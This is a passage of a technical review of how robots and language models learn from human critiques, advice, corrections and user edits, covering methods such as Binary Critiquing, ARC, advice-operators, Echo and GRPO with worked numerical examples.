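Suppose the delivery robot reaches the door in a situation that lies 0.20 from a stored example of turning late and 0.25 from a stored example of turning early. It copies the late turn, and the teacher flags it. With κ = 0.1, the multiplier of the late example rises from 1 to 1.5, so its apparent distance becomes 0.30 and the robot will turn early next time.

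Dividing by the distance means that a flag penalizes closer examples more. If the two examples had been 1.00 and 1.25 away, a flag would raise the multiplier only to 1.1, and the robot would switch only after three flags. A distant example may be good in its own surroundings, and the robot may have used it only because nothing closer was available.

However, the multiplier applies everywhere, so flagging a late turn at this door also makes the robot less likely to turn late at another door where that would be right. The algorithm also can't produce an action that nobody has demonstrated. If all the stored examples near the door are late turns, flagging them only makes the robot switch from one late turn to another. Argall and her colleagues later developed advice-operators, which let a teacher change the stored actions themselves.

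Argall and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to intercept a moving ball. Critiques improved the robot's success rate and efficiency. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) later called the method Binary Critiquing in *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, and reported that the learner had outperformed its teacher on both measures. This is possible because demonstrations include some of the teacher's own poor actions, and flags reduce their influence.

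Argall and colleagues argue that the method suits people because the teacher only has to judge the performance, without guessing which critique would have the right effect on the algorithm. They write that people are generally better at assigning credit to performances than to algorithms.

### Good actions, bad actions and the ones nobody marked

Binary Critiquing learns only from the teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) combined critiques with practice, so that the learner could also improve by itself between sessions. They tested this on a battle in Wargus, a real-time strategy game, with five units on each side. Every 20 game cycles, the policy chose a target for each of its units from all ten on the map, including its own. A person could hardly have taught this live or demonstrated it, because the battle moves fast and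 all the units act at once. Human players usually leave such fighting to the game's built-in behaviour.

The critic scrolled through a recorded battle and could mark any action of any unit as good or bad, including actions the unit had not taken. Marking one of those as good amounts to advice. Each situation then had a set of good actions, c⁺, and a set of bad ones, c⁻. Both sets were often empty because the critic did not have to mark everything.

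Critics left most actions unmarked, so an algorithm needs some assumption about them. Suppose a critic marks "attack the wounded enemy" as good and leaves "attack the archer" unmarked, although it would have been just as good. An algorithm that treats the marked actions as the only good ones will adjust its policy to distinguish between the two, which may distort the rest of the policy.

Judah and colleagues assumed that the critic has in mind a set of equally acceptable actions and that the marks reveal only part of it. Their user model gives each action a probability of belonging to this set:

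- 1 − ε⁺ if the critic marked it good
- ε⁻ if the critic marked it bad
- δ if the critic left it unmarked

The noise rates ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the probabilities that a "good" mark and a "bad" mark, respectively, are mistaken. If both are 0.2, the marks' consistency C, which Advise uses, is 0.8. The prior δ is 0.5 if the critic's silence is uninformative.

The policy only has to choose some acceptable action, and it doesn't matter which. The probability that it does so is the probability of choosing each action times the probability that the action is acceptable, added up over all the actions. Let π(c⁺) be the policy's total probability of choosing an action marked good, and π(c⁻) the same for bad. The sum is then

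(1 − ε⁺) π(c⁺) + ε⁻ π(c⁻) + δ (1 − π(c⁺) − π(c⁻))

The loss for that situation is the negative logarithm of this sum, rearranged as

L = −log[δ + (1 − ε⁺ − δ) π(c⁺) + (ε⁻ − δ) π(c⁻)]

The total loss is the sum of the losses for all the marked situations. This formula takes much less computation than the direct calculation, which would go through every possible set of acceptable actions, and ten actions can form 1,024 such sets.

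Suppose training raises the policy's probability of choosing a good action from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers its probability of choosing a bad one from 0.5 to 0.1. The probability of choosing an unmarked action stays at 0.3. The table shows the effect with δ = 0.5 and natural logarithms.

| | Probability of an acceptable action, before | After | Loss before | Loss after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
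| No assumed noise | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 20% noise | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The same change in the policy improves its score less when the algorithm allows for mistakes in the labels, because some actions labelled "good" may be bad and some labelled "bad" may be good.

A "bad" mark is useful even if the critic doesn't suggest an alternative. If the policy moves 0.4 of its probability from the bad actions to the unmarked ones and leaves the good ones at 0.2, the loss without noise still falls by 0.45. The unmarked actions might be wrong too, but under this model they have an even chance of being right.

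The assumed noise also limits how much a mistaken mark can influence the policy. With no noise, the loss grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty in an action the critic marked bad. With 20% noise, the loss can't exceed 1.61. However, Judah and colleagues set both noise rates to zero in their experiments, so the learner treated every mark as correct.

### How much weight the critiques get

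After each critique session, the learner fought more battles by itself and recorded them. It then chose its policy parameters θ to maximise

J = λU − (1 − λ)L

Here U is an estimate of the total reward that the policy would earn, and L is the loss on the critiques. The reward came from the game, which gave points for inflicting damage and killing enemies and deducted points for receiving damage and losing units. The algorithm computed U by averaging the scores of the recorded battles, so it didn't need to fight new battles for every candidate policy. It gave more weight to battles that the candidate was more likely to produce than the policy that fought them was.

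The weight λ balances practice against critiques. With λ = 1 the learner learns only from its practice, and with λ = 0 only from the critiques. Judah and colleagues found it difficult to fix λ in advance, because the best value varied widely with the user, the task and the quality of the data. Their algorithm therefore trained a policy with each of eleven evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, ran all eleven policies in the game, and kept the one that scored best.

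Choosing λ by trial offers some protection against a poor critic. If the critiques lead to losing policies, a higher λ will perform better in the trials. Unlike Advise, the algorithm doesn't need the critic's reliability as an input, but it does need a reward from the game to compare values of λ, so a robot whose only reward comes from the critic couldn't choose λ this way.

### Simulated runs with real critiques

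Judah and colleagues first tested the method without anyone present, using critiques from four participants in their user study. They gave the learner a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each person's marks and let it practise for up to 100 battles. Scores are averages over five runs. The size of a score is the number of hit points, a measure of health, that the winning side had left, and the score is positive if the learner's side won.

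After 100 battles of practice without critiques, the learner scored −79.2 on one map and −33.7 on the other. After 500 battles, it still scored only −7.4 and 12.1. With all of a person's critiques and 100 battles, it won every time and scored between 87.6 and 161.2.

The number of marks was a poor guide to their value. User 4 gave only 33, and with these the learner scored 160.0 before any practice at all. User 3 gave 115 marks on the same map, and with no practice the learner lost:

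| User 3's marks used | No practice | 10 battles | 20 battles | 100 battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −230.9 | −188.6 | −170.5 | −79.2 |
| A quarter | −119.0 | −123.6 | −105.4 | −49.0 |
| Half | −86.0 | −38.2 | −38.2 | −9.0 |
| Three quarters | −130.0 | −88.3 | −28.4 | 76.8 |
| All | −96.0 | −93.0 | 65.9 | 92.6 |

Training on three quarters of the marks instead of half made the policy worse at first. Judah and colleagues suggest that the added critiques may have contained mistakes, which hurt the policy until the learner had practised enough to outweigh them. After 20 battles the policy trained on the larger set was ahead, and after 100 it was ahead by 86 points. So the extra critiques also contained useful information, but the learner could use it only in combination with practice.

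The paper describes User 3 as the only exception to the rule that more critiques help, but its results include another. With a quarter of User 2's marks, the learner scored −83.0 after 100 battles, well below the −33.7 it reached on that map with no critiques. Trying different weights didn't prevent this, probably because the critiques had also shaped the policy that fought the practice battles, which affected the situations the learner learned from.

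### The ten-person study

Ten people who didn't know the system took part in the user study, six of them with a background in computer science. Each person taught one learner with critiques alone on one map, and another with critiques plus practice on the other map. They had 30 minutes for critiques alone and 60 for critiques plus practice, because each practice period took three to seven minutes.

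Practice had helped in the simulated runs, but participants did slightly better without it. By the paper's totals, 9 of the 10 participants reached a score of 50 with critiques alone, and 6 of 10 did with critiques plus practice. For a score of 80, the counts were 6 and 4, and 2 reached 100 with each version.

The gap at 50 may be smaller than it looks. The separate results for the two maps add up to 8 of 10 people for critiques plus practice, not 6, and they match the paper's text, in which everyone on the second map reached 50 with either version. The whole difference would then come from the first map, where five of six people reached 50 with critiques alone and two of four did with practice added. With groups this small, one or two people could account for the difference.

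Judah and colleagues offer several possible reasons, based on a questionnaire and on watching the participants. With critiques alone, people saw the effect of their remarks almost immediately, so they gave more advice, and perhaps better advice. Most gave nearly twice as much as they gave to the other version. Some were also frustrated when a policy played badly after practice and seemed not to have followed their advice, which probably made their later critiques worse.

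The practice periods may also have been too short to make up for the smaller number of critiques. Judah and colleagues point out that in real use a person wouldn't have to sit and wait, and could check on the learner now and then. They planned a study in which people checked in this way.

### Critiques as evidence about a hidden reward

Both of these methods use critiques to change the policy directly, whereas *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) uses them to infer what the critic wants. Its algorithm, ARC, assumes that the critic has in mind a reward function that the robot can't see. The robot shows a trajectory, the critic divides it into good and bad segments, and the robot updates its beliefs about the reward. It can then use those beliefs to plan for situations that no one has critiqued.

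This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of behaviour from a reward. For a candidate reward R, ARC calculates the action values Q of the best policy under R. The probability that action a is right in situation s is then

P(good | R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(α Q) over all the available actions. The probability of "bad" is 1 minus this. The constant α expresses confidence in the critic, so with a high α a single mark can practically rule out a candidate reward. ARC multiplies these probabilities over all the labelled steps to find out how well each candidate explains the critiques.

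Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to two explanations, that the critic cares only about speed or that the critic cares about keeping clear of the door frame. A late turn is right with probability 0.8 under the first explanation and 0.1 under the second. The critic marks the turn bad, which had probability 0.2 under the first and 0.9 under the second. The robot now assigns a probability of 0.9 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.82, to the explanation that clearance matters.

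Feedback on the corridor is less informative. If driving straight along it is right with probability 0.9 under both explanations, a "good" for the corridor does not change the robot's beliefs.

ARC uses this difference to choose what to show the critic. For each step of a possible trajectory, it calculates how far its probability estimates would shift if the critic marked the step good, and how far if the critic marked it bad. The shift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. ARC then weights each shift by the probability of that mark. Without the weights, it would favor steps where an almost impossible mark would change its estimates greatly. In the example, the expected gain is about 0.4 bits for the late turn and zero for the corridor.

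The gain from a whole trajectory is the sum of the gains from its steps. Each step counts for 10% less than the one before, because later predictions depend on guesses about how the critic will label earlier steps. ARC can't examine every trajectory, since even four possible moves over eight steps give 65,536 sequences. It draws candidate rewards from its current probability distribution, works out the best policy for each, and compares the trajectories these policies would produce, so that each trajectory at least has a consistent goal. Picking the most informative move at each step would also be faster than examining every trajectory, but it could make the robot twitch back and forth, which no person could sensibly judge.

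### ARC against random and single-action questions

Cui and Niekum tested ARC in simulation, using a program with access to the true reward as the critic. It labelled each step by whether it was optimal. The main task was to move around an 8 × 8 grid whose squares had different features, such as colours, with a hidden reward for each feature. They compared ARC with two baselines over 100 random grids. One showed the critic trajectories chosen at random. The other, active sampling, used individual situations instead of trajectories. It selected those where the right action was most uncertain and had the critic supply that action.

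In grids with 48 features, ARC produced a much better policy than random trajectories did after the same number of rounds. It started behind active sampling and slowly caught up. Cui and Niekum had expected this, because being told the right action is more informative than being told that one of several wrong actions is wrong. In simpler grids, ARC was slightly ahead of active sampling after 12 rounds.

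ARC beat both baselines when Cui and Niekum compared them by the critic's effort. The critic marked about two boundaries on average in an eight-step trajectory, while active sampling required eight separate answers. But this comparison counts marking a boundary as being as much work as naming one right action, and it ignores the time spent watching. Whether people would find ARC easier depends on how long it takes them to watch a trajectory and decide where it went wrong.

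In a second task, a simulated robot learned where to place an object relative to two others on a table. ARC was ahead of both baselines after five rounds. Active sampling was at a disadvantage because some situations had several equally good actions, and it could learn of only one.

Cui and Niekum also introduced random errors in up to 40% of the labels. Lowering α, which reduces the algorithm's confidence in each label, improved the results at the highest error rate. However, the errors were again random, and the simulated critic never misunderstood the task. A person dividing a trajectory into optimal and suboptimal actions may not know which actions are optimal, and Cui and Niekum left a study with people for future work.

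ARC is also slow. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) measured it at about 866 seconds per round on an 8 × 8 grid in a follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A critic would wait more than 14 minutes for a trajectory of eight moves, and participants in the Wargus study disliked waiting half as long.

Their alternative, ActiveVaR, takes about 0.01 seconds. For each possible starting point, it estimates the current policy's loss compared with the best policy under each of many plausible rewards. It takes the 95th-percentile loss, a bad case but not the worst, and picks the starting point where this is highest. It then runs the current policy from there, and the critic critiques the result. ActiveVaR learned less per trajectory than ARC but more than random choice. It also shows the critic what the robot would really do, while ARC may show a trajectory based only on a guess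 about the reward. The critiques can stop once the estimated loss falls below a chosen limit.

Researchers are still working on how to choose whole trajectories by how informative they would be. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical guarantee for one such method, though the method uses demonstrations rather than critiques. The paper also shows that an earlier rule for choosing trajectories could query the same uninformative situation forever.

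### Models that mark the recordings

Recent robot systems produce far more recordings than people can review, so their designers have begun to train models to mark the good and bad stretches. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses a model of task progress to find the poor stretches in robot runs that succeeded with human help. The model flagged hesitation when the robot was inserting a part and wrong grasps when it was picking one up. The algorithm corrects the action values only for the flagged stretches.

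The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) also judges each segment separately from the run's outcome. If a robot picks up a block properly but drops it later, the pickup can still become a training example. One model judges the segment from the program's code and output, and a second checks the video. The second model rejected a grasp that the first had accepted.

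Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, tested model-generated critiques on real robots in four laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator. Two people supervised twelve robots. One watched them and signalled when a robot needed help, and the other took over by remote control and steered it out of trouble. A model called VLAC-CUT labelled stretches of the robots' own recordings as progress, idling, causing a failure or recovering from one. The next round of training used only the progress and recovery stretches and the human takeovers.

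Zhai and colleagues compared this with training on the same number of human takeovers without the robots' own recordings. Adding the selected stretches made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large, depending on the task. They left out the bad stretches because successful runs often contained repeated errors and recoveries, which the policy would otherwise learn to imitate.

VLAC-CUT was much better at recognising progress than setbacks. On held-out recordings, its average precision was 96% when ranking movements towards the goal and 39% for movements away from it. Setbacks are rarer and therefore harder to rank well, and the best of the other models reached only 22% for setbacks.

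Unlike Binary Critiquing or the Wargus learner, HELP doesn't train the policy to avoid the stretches it has marked as bad. Zhai and colleagues train the policy to reproduce recorded actions, and they found no sufficiently reliable way to teach avoidance with this method. The robot instead learns what to do in those situations from its own successful recoveries and from the operator who takes over.

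## Advice and corrections that say what to do instead

An operator who takes over a robot gives it an action to copy, while a critique only rules one out. Advice adds more to a critique when the robot has more actions to choose from. If the delivery robot can only turn left or right, ruling out left leaves only right. If it has eight possible actions and only one is correct, ruling out a wrong one leaves seven. Trying all eight in random order would take 4.5 attempts on average to find the correct one, whereas advice identifies it immediately.

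Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, express this difference in bits of information. Naming one of n actions conveys log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight actions, while a yes-or-no judgement conveys at most 1 bit. Steering is an extreme case because ruling out one angle leaves almost all the others possible.

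Giving advice is also harder than giving critiques, because a critic can wait to see how an action turns out, while an adviser usually has to know the right action beforehand. This gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. Bad advice can also go uncorrected, because a learner that avoids an action on someone's advice may never find out that the action was good.

### Rules as advice

The earlier form of advice was a written rule. In 1996, Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik built a system that accepted rules while it was learning. A person wrote the rules in a simple programming language, for example that the player should move east if an enemy is close to the west. The system translated each rule into extra units and connections in the neural network that estimated the value of each action. Further practice could then refine or override the rule.

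A single rule covers every situation that meets its conditions, so it can replace many marks. But the adviser first has to learn the language for writing rules, and a bad rule misleads the learner every time it applies, as the ladder rule did in Kangaroo. Bignold and colleagues describe a later method that keeps general advice and applies it to similar situations, but relies on it less over time unless the person gives new advice.

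### Advice-operators

A rule like "move east" suits a game with a few possible moves, but a mobile robot needs exact speeds and turning rates many times a second, which nobody can dictate. In *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2008) let the teacher give simple advice and had the computer work out the numbers.

The robot first learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task. The teacher picks a stretch of the recorded attempt and chooses an operation, such as "increase speed", from a list. The operation is a small formula that changes each recorded action in the stretch. The algorithm pairs each changed action with the situation in which the robot took the original action, adds these pairs to the training data, and derives the policy again.

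Suppose a delivery robot takes two seconds to approach a door and turn. It approaches at 1.0 metres per second, slows to 0.9 as it starts to turn, and leaves the turn at 0.5. The teacher selects these two seconds and chooses "slower here", which multiplies every speed by 0.8, so the three speeds become 0.8, 0.72 and 0.4. At 30 actions per second, this one piece of advice produces 60 new training examples. They include approaching this door at 0.8 metres per second, which neither the teacher nor the robot has ever done. Binary Critiquing, an earlier method by Argall and colleagues, could only have made the robot switch to another speed it had already stored.

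If 0.8 is still too fast, the teacher can give the same advice after the next run, which brings the speed down to 0.64. The teacher needs to watch that run, because changing one quantity can have an unwanted effect on another. Suppose the robot turns at 0.5 radians per second. At 1.0 metres per second it follows a curve with a radius of 2 metres, but at 0.8 the radius shrinks to 1.6, and the robot may clip the near side of the door frame. The teacher can also only ask for changes that an engineer has defined beforehand.

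Argall and colleagues tested the method by having a Segway RMP, a robot built on the two-wheeled Segway base, drive to a set position. Advice made the robot succeed more often and position itself more accurately. It did about as well as, or better than, a robot that received more demonstrations instead.

A later comparison favoured advice more clearly. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2012), in *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control*, found that feedback, including advice-operators, improved a policy more than further demonstrations did, and with less data. The two methods also produced data about different situations and actions, as expected, since the feedback responds to the robot's own mistakes.

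### People who judged and people who advised

Bignold and colleagues studied the teachers instead of the learner. They recruited 20 university students with no machine learning experience. Ten could agree or disagree with the learner's last action ("evaluative advice"), and the other ten could tell the learner what to do next ("informative advice").

The task was Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car at the bottom of a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving, and the experimenters explained this to all participants before they started.

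At each step, participants had half a second to press a key, though they could adjust this limit. "Agree" added 1 to the car's reward and "disagree" subtracted 1. If a participant recommended left or right, the car went that way. Participants stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired of helping.

The advisers gave feedback on more than twice as many steps as the critics, and used almost twice as large a share of their opportunities to give it. Their feedback was also almost twice as accurate, measured against the best policy. Bignold and colleagues conclude that people are willing to help for longer when they can give advice. However, the two groups reported being about equally content with the time they had spent.

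The statistics are also weaker than the conclusion suggests. The difference in the number of steps had a p-value of 0.037, so a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if the type of feedback had no effect. For the share of opportunities, the p-value was 0.11. The paper counts this as significant because it replaces the usual threshold of 0.05 with 0.1146, which is the p-value of another of its results. The difference in accuracy was much clearer.

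Bignold and colleagues think that slow reactions explain much of the difference in accuracy between advisers and critics. If "go right" arrives one step late, it is usually still correct, because the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. A judgement that arrives a step late is applied to the next action instead of the one the critic meant, so if the car is choosing at random among its three actions (left, right and no acceleration), a late "good" is correct only one time in three. The advisers' mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while the critics' mistakes followed no clear pattern.

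The critics also tended to be generous. On average, 66% of their judgements were positive, and none of the ten gave more negative than positive judgements.

The experiment removed the main disadvantage of advice, because everyone already knew the right action. The advisers could apply the rule to the car's movement without looking at the action it had chosen, while the critics also had to check that action. The result might be reversed on a task that the teacher can judge but not perform.

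The experiment also didn't test which group's cars learned better. For evidence on that, Bignold and colleagues rely on Griffith and colleagues' comparison of Advise with reward-based methods, describing it as a comparison between recommending actions and judging them. But the simulated teacher in Griffith and colleagues' experiment marked actions as right or wrong for every method. The experiment compared different ways of using the same judgements, so it can't show that advice teaches more than critique.

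### Advice that is often wrong or missing

The car in Bignold and colleagues' experiment obeyed every recommendation, which is risky when the adviser is unreliable, as the table-wiping robot showed. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) gave the learner a way to decide when to take advice. They chose action advice partly because people in their preliminary experiments had preferred giving it over critiques.

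Their learner had to find an object in a maze in a copy of Minecraft, using only the images on the screen. At each step, an arbiter chose between a random action, the action the learner's neural network rated highest, and the adviser's action. The adviser labeled every possible action good or bad, and the system picked one of the good ones at random. Because the advice never became part of the reward, nobody had to decide how many points it was worth.

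The arbiter's confidence check consults the adviser with probability

p = 1 / (1 − ½ ln(l / l_max))

where l is the network's current prediction error and l_max is the largest error so far. When the error is at its maximum, p is 1. When it has fallen to a tenth of the maximum, p is about 0.46, and at a hundredth it is about 0.30. The learner therefore asks for less advice as its own predictions improve.

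A second check, for consensus, tracks how often the adviser agrees with the network. Each agreement raises the probability of following the advice by 0.4%, and each disagreement lowers it by 0.2%. A small adjustment also moves the probability towards one half. The check is meant to screen out an adviser whose suggestions make no sense. But early in training the network has learned very little, so disagreeing with it is weak evidence against the adviser.

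Lin and colleagues tested the arbiter with a simulated adviser that had the best action for every position but gave wrong answers at a set rate. On an easy map, advice made no difference. On a harder map, accurate advice sped up learning and made the results much less dependent on luck. Without advice, some runs found a good route and many ran out of time. When the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which amounts to random advice, the learner did about as well as without an adviser.

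It is unclear whether the consensus check helped. It slightly slowed learning when the adviser was perfect, and it seemed to cancel the benefit of the advice as the adviser's accuracy fell. Lin and colleagues suggest that their simulated adviser may have been harsher than a person would be, since it could repeatedly tell the learner to walk into a wall. They also argue that the method can cope with an adviser who is often silent, because silence can't be worse than wrong advice, but they didn't test silence separately.

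### Corrections by hand, touch and voice

Someone teaching a robot arm may know exactly what movement it should make but have no easy way to specify the angle of every joint. In Argall, Sauser and Billard's *Tactile Guidance for Policy Adaptation*, the teacher corrects the robot through a touch-sensitive interface on its body, and the algorithm uses the touches to refine a policy learned from demonstrations. Argall, Sauser and colleagues (2010) write in *Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction* that such corrections can also be used to adapt an existing behaviour for a new policy.

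A correction can also change the steps of a skill. *Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (2018) describes an earlier method that stores a skill as a series of keyframes, the main positions the arm passes through. The teacher can add or remove keyframes in later sessions. For example, if the arm knocks over a cup on its way to a shelf, adding one keyframe above the cup could fix the problem.

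Spoken advice is easier for the teacher to give but harder for the learner to use. An instruction such as "slower" needs something like an advice-operator to turn it into speeds, and the system also has to work out which part of the movement the speaker means. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) combined people's verbal instructions with reinforcement learning and argued that such algorithms should account for how people intuitively teach.

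Recent robot systems often use takeovers, because these avoid the translation. In HELP, for example, recordings of human takeovers went straight into the training data. The timing of a takeover also works as a critique, since it implies that the robot was doing something wrong just before. But an operator's correction is rarely the only good one, or even the best. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) allows for this by treating a correction as evidence for a range of acceptable actions.

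### Three uses for one edit

Users of writing and coding assistants often correct them by editing their output. Nobody has to pay them for this, and they have a reason to do it properly because they need the result. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to learn from these edits.

Suppose a user asks for an email to tell a colleague that a parcel will be late. The assistant writes 60 words, beginning with "I hope this message finds you well". The user deletes those seven words and sends the rest. An algorithm can use this edit as

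- a demonstration, by training the model to produce the edited email
- a preference, by training the model to favour the edited email over the draft
- a cost of 7/60, or about 0.12, by training a second model to predict how much editing a draft will need, and then training the assistant to keep that number low

To learn from preferences, Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Let D′ be the rise in the log-probability of the edited text since training began, and D the same rise for the draft. DPO maximises log σ(β(D′ − D)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Training can raise this score by making the edited text more likely, the draft less likely, or both.

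The best way to use edits depends on how thorough they are. If the user fixes everything, the edited text is worth copying. If they fix only the worst sentence, copying their version also teaches the model the remaining faults. In that case, a preference for the edited text over the draft is still accurate, because it requires only that the edited text be better.

Misra and colleagues formalize this. If a user has at least a probability g of turning any draft into the ideal text in a single edit, then under their model of how people edit, editing reduces the drafts' distance from the ideal by at least the fraction g. With g = 0.3, a model that copies the edits perfectly could still be up to 70% as far from the ideal as it was originally.

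The tests of the demonstration and preference methods used summaries and emails, with language models as the users. Each simulated user had a hidden list of preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". Thorough users edited drafts to fit every preference on their list, while partial users edited for only some of them. After training, a thorough user edited 200 new drafts from each model. The table shows the average amount edited as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better.

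| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstration | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, copying edited summaries worked much better when the edits were thorough than when they were partial, and preference training did better than copying when the edits were partial. But preference training on thoroughly edited summaries made the model worse than no training. The preference-trained models, including those that combined both methods, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before counting the edits, but it may still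 have affected the scores.

Training one model on both objectives gave the best summaries, but it hardly helped with emails when the edits were partial. The last row of the table shows a more cautious approach, which keeps all three trained models, tracks how much editing each one's drafts need, and mostly uses the one whose drafts need the least while occasionally trying the others. It was never the best, but it was within 0.09 of the best in every column. The pattern was similar when a different language model simulated the user at test time.

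Misra and colleagues found the cost method difficult to implement, so it exists only in theory so far. They also leave testing with real people to future work, so their results depend on how closely a language model given a list of preferences resembles a person fixing an email.

### Edits by working programmers

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used edits by real people. Its system suggests code in CodeBuddy, a programming assistant with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. Each user triggers about 273 suggestions a day.

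For each suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks what appears between them as the programmer accepts the suggestion, changes it or types something else. When the programmer moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, the system takes whatever is there as the right answer. This is often far more code than a single suggestion should contain, so a language model trims it. A language model also removes faulty code, passwords and samples that don't fit their context.

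Echo treats an edit as a demonstration and trains the model to produce the trimmed code from the surrounding code. The training doesn't use the rejected suggestion. About one in eleven samples is empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. These are the company's own figures, and the five-month rise is a before-and-after comparison over a period when the team kept improving how it selected data. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions when its confidence is low. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company, so the higher acceptance rate there didn't come only from making fewer suggestions.

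### What an edit leaves out

An edit, like a correction to the delivery robot's steering, shows what one user wanted in one case but not why. The person who deleted "I hope this message finds you well" may dislike the phrase, prefer short emails, or have been writing to a close friend. A model that infers the wrong reason could leave pleasantries out of a letter to a new client.

Further edits can narrow down the reason. If the same user keeps the phrase in emails to clients, they probably don't dislike it. Misra and colleagues' experiments required this kind of inference, because each type of article came with different hidden preferences and the model had to infer which ones applied. It succeeded only some of the time. It had learned to write summaries as questions and answers, for example, but didn't reliably use that style in the right places. In one case the user wanted it and got ordinary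 prose, and in another the user wanted foreshadowing and emojis and got questions and answers.

Edits from many people can also keep one person's habits from dominating. Echo's gains among outside users suggest that it learned more than the customs of one company. Echo gives less weight to edits that the model considers very unlikely, such as large pasted blocks. This reduces noise, but it may also discount the preferences of someone who works in an unusual way for a good reason. The reason for an edit matters less for code, because code has to run regardless of why it was changed. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that creative work often has no single correct answer.

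The system could also ask the user which features of a task are relevant. Robohub's *A faster way to teach a robot* describes a method in which a robot fails at a task and the user demonstrates what it should have done. The system then shows the user what changes would have let the robot succeed, and asks which features don't matter. If the colour of a mug is irrelevant, the system generates many more demonstrations with mugs of other colours. *Bridging the Gap*, which turns human advice into synthetic experiences for a learner in a Minecraft-like game, hides the irrelevant parts of each image for a similar purpose. But questions take up the user's time, and Bignold and colleagues cite studies in which people became bored and frustrated when they had to answer a stream of them.

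Edits are harder to learn from when the final version isn't what the user wanted. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a compromise, such as a quick fix. Someone may also leave a mediocre paragraph alone because rewriting it would take too long, and an algorithm that judges text by how much the user edits it would then treat the paragraph as perfect. More data doesn't help if many people take the same shortcut. A short written comment would help, because a programmer who writes "temporary fix, replace after the release" has told the system not to copy the code.

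## Written critiques as training signal for language models

A written comment can explain why a change is needed, which an edit alone does not, but engineers have to decide how to use that comment to update a model's weights.

Suppose a language model turns doctors' notes into short summaries for patients. In one patient's notes, the doctor prescribes 500 mg of amoxicillin, an antibiotic, three times a day for a week. The model writes, "You have a chest infection. Take amoxicillin for seven days and finish the course." The doctor replies, "You left out the dose; the rest is fine."

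Training should make the model include the dose in the next patient's summary without being told. Researchers have developed four main ways to do this, and each uses different information from the doctor's critique.

### Reducing the critique to a score

The simplest way to train a language model on a written critique is to replace the critique with a score or a preference. Instead of writing that a summary omits the dose, a doctor, or a reward model standing in for the doctor, might give the summary 7 out of 10 or prefer another summary that includes the dose. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the information this discards. A critic might call one answer redundant but correct and another compact but full of typos, and both critiques could become a reward of 0.8.

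Many current systems learn from such scores with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024. The model writes several answers to the same request, and each answer gets the advantage

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four summaries and only one includes the dose. That one gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the summary with the dose has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58.

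GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it. Training on the three incomplete summaries therefore makes "finish the course" less likely, although the doctor had no objection to it. The complete summary's larger advantage cancels this out if that summary also contains the phrase. Otherwise, the model becomes less likely to use a good phrase. The advantages convey neither half of the doctor's sentence, so the model needs many more attempts to learn that the dose was what mattered.

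If all four summaries omit the dose, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that succeeds in a fraction ε of its attempts needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the right change reliably. A model that includes the dose one time in a hundred would therefore need roughly a hundred summaries.

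### Imitating a revised answer

The second way is to have the model revise its answer using the critique, then train it to produce the revision from the original request alone. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to train summarisers on human critiques. Their model wrote several revisions of each summary, and the algorithm trained it on the revision most similar to the critique. They reported that 100 critiques brought a GPT-3 model to roughly human level at summarising. In their larger 2023 version, a language model picked the revision that best incorporated the critique.

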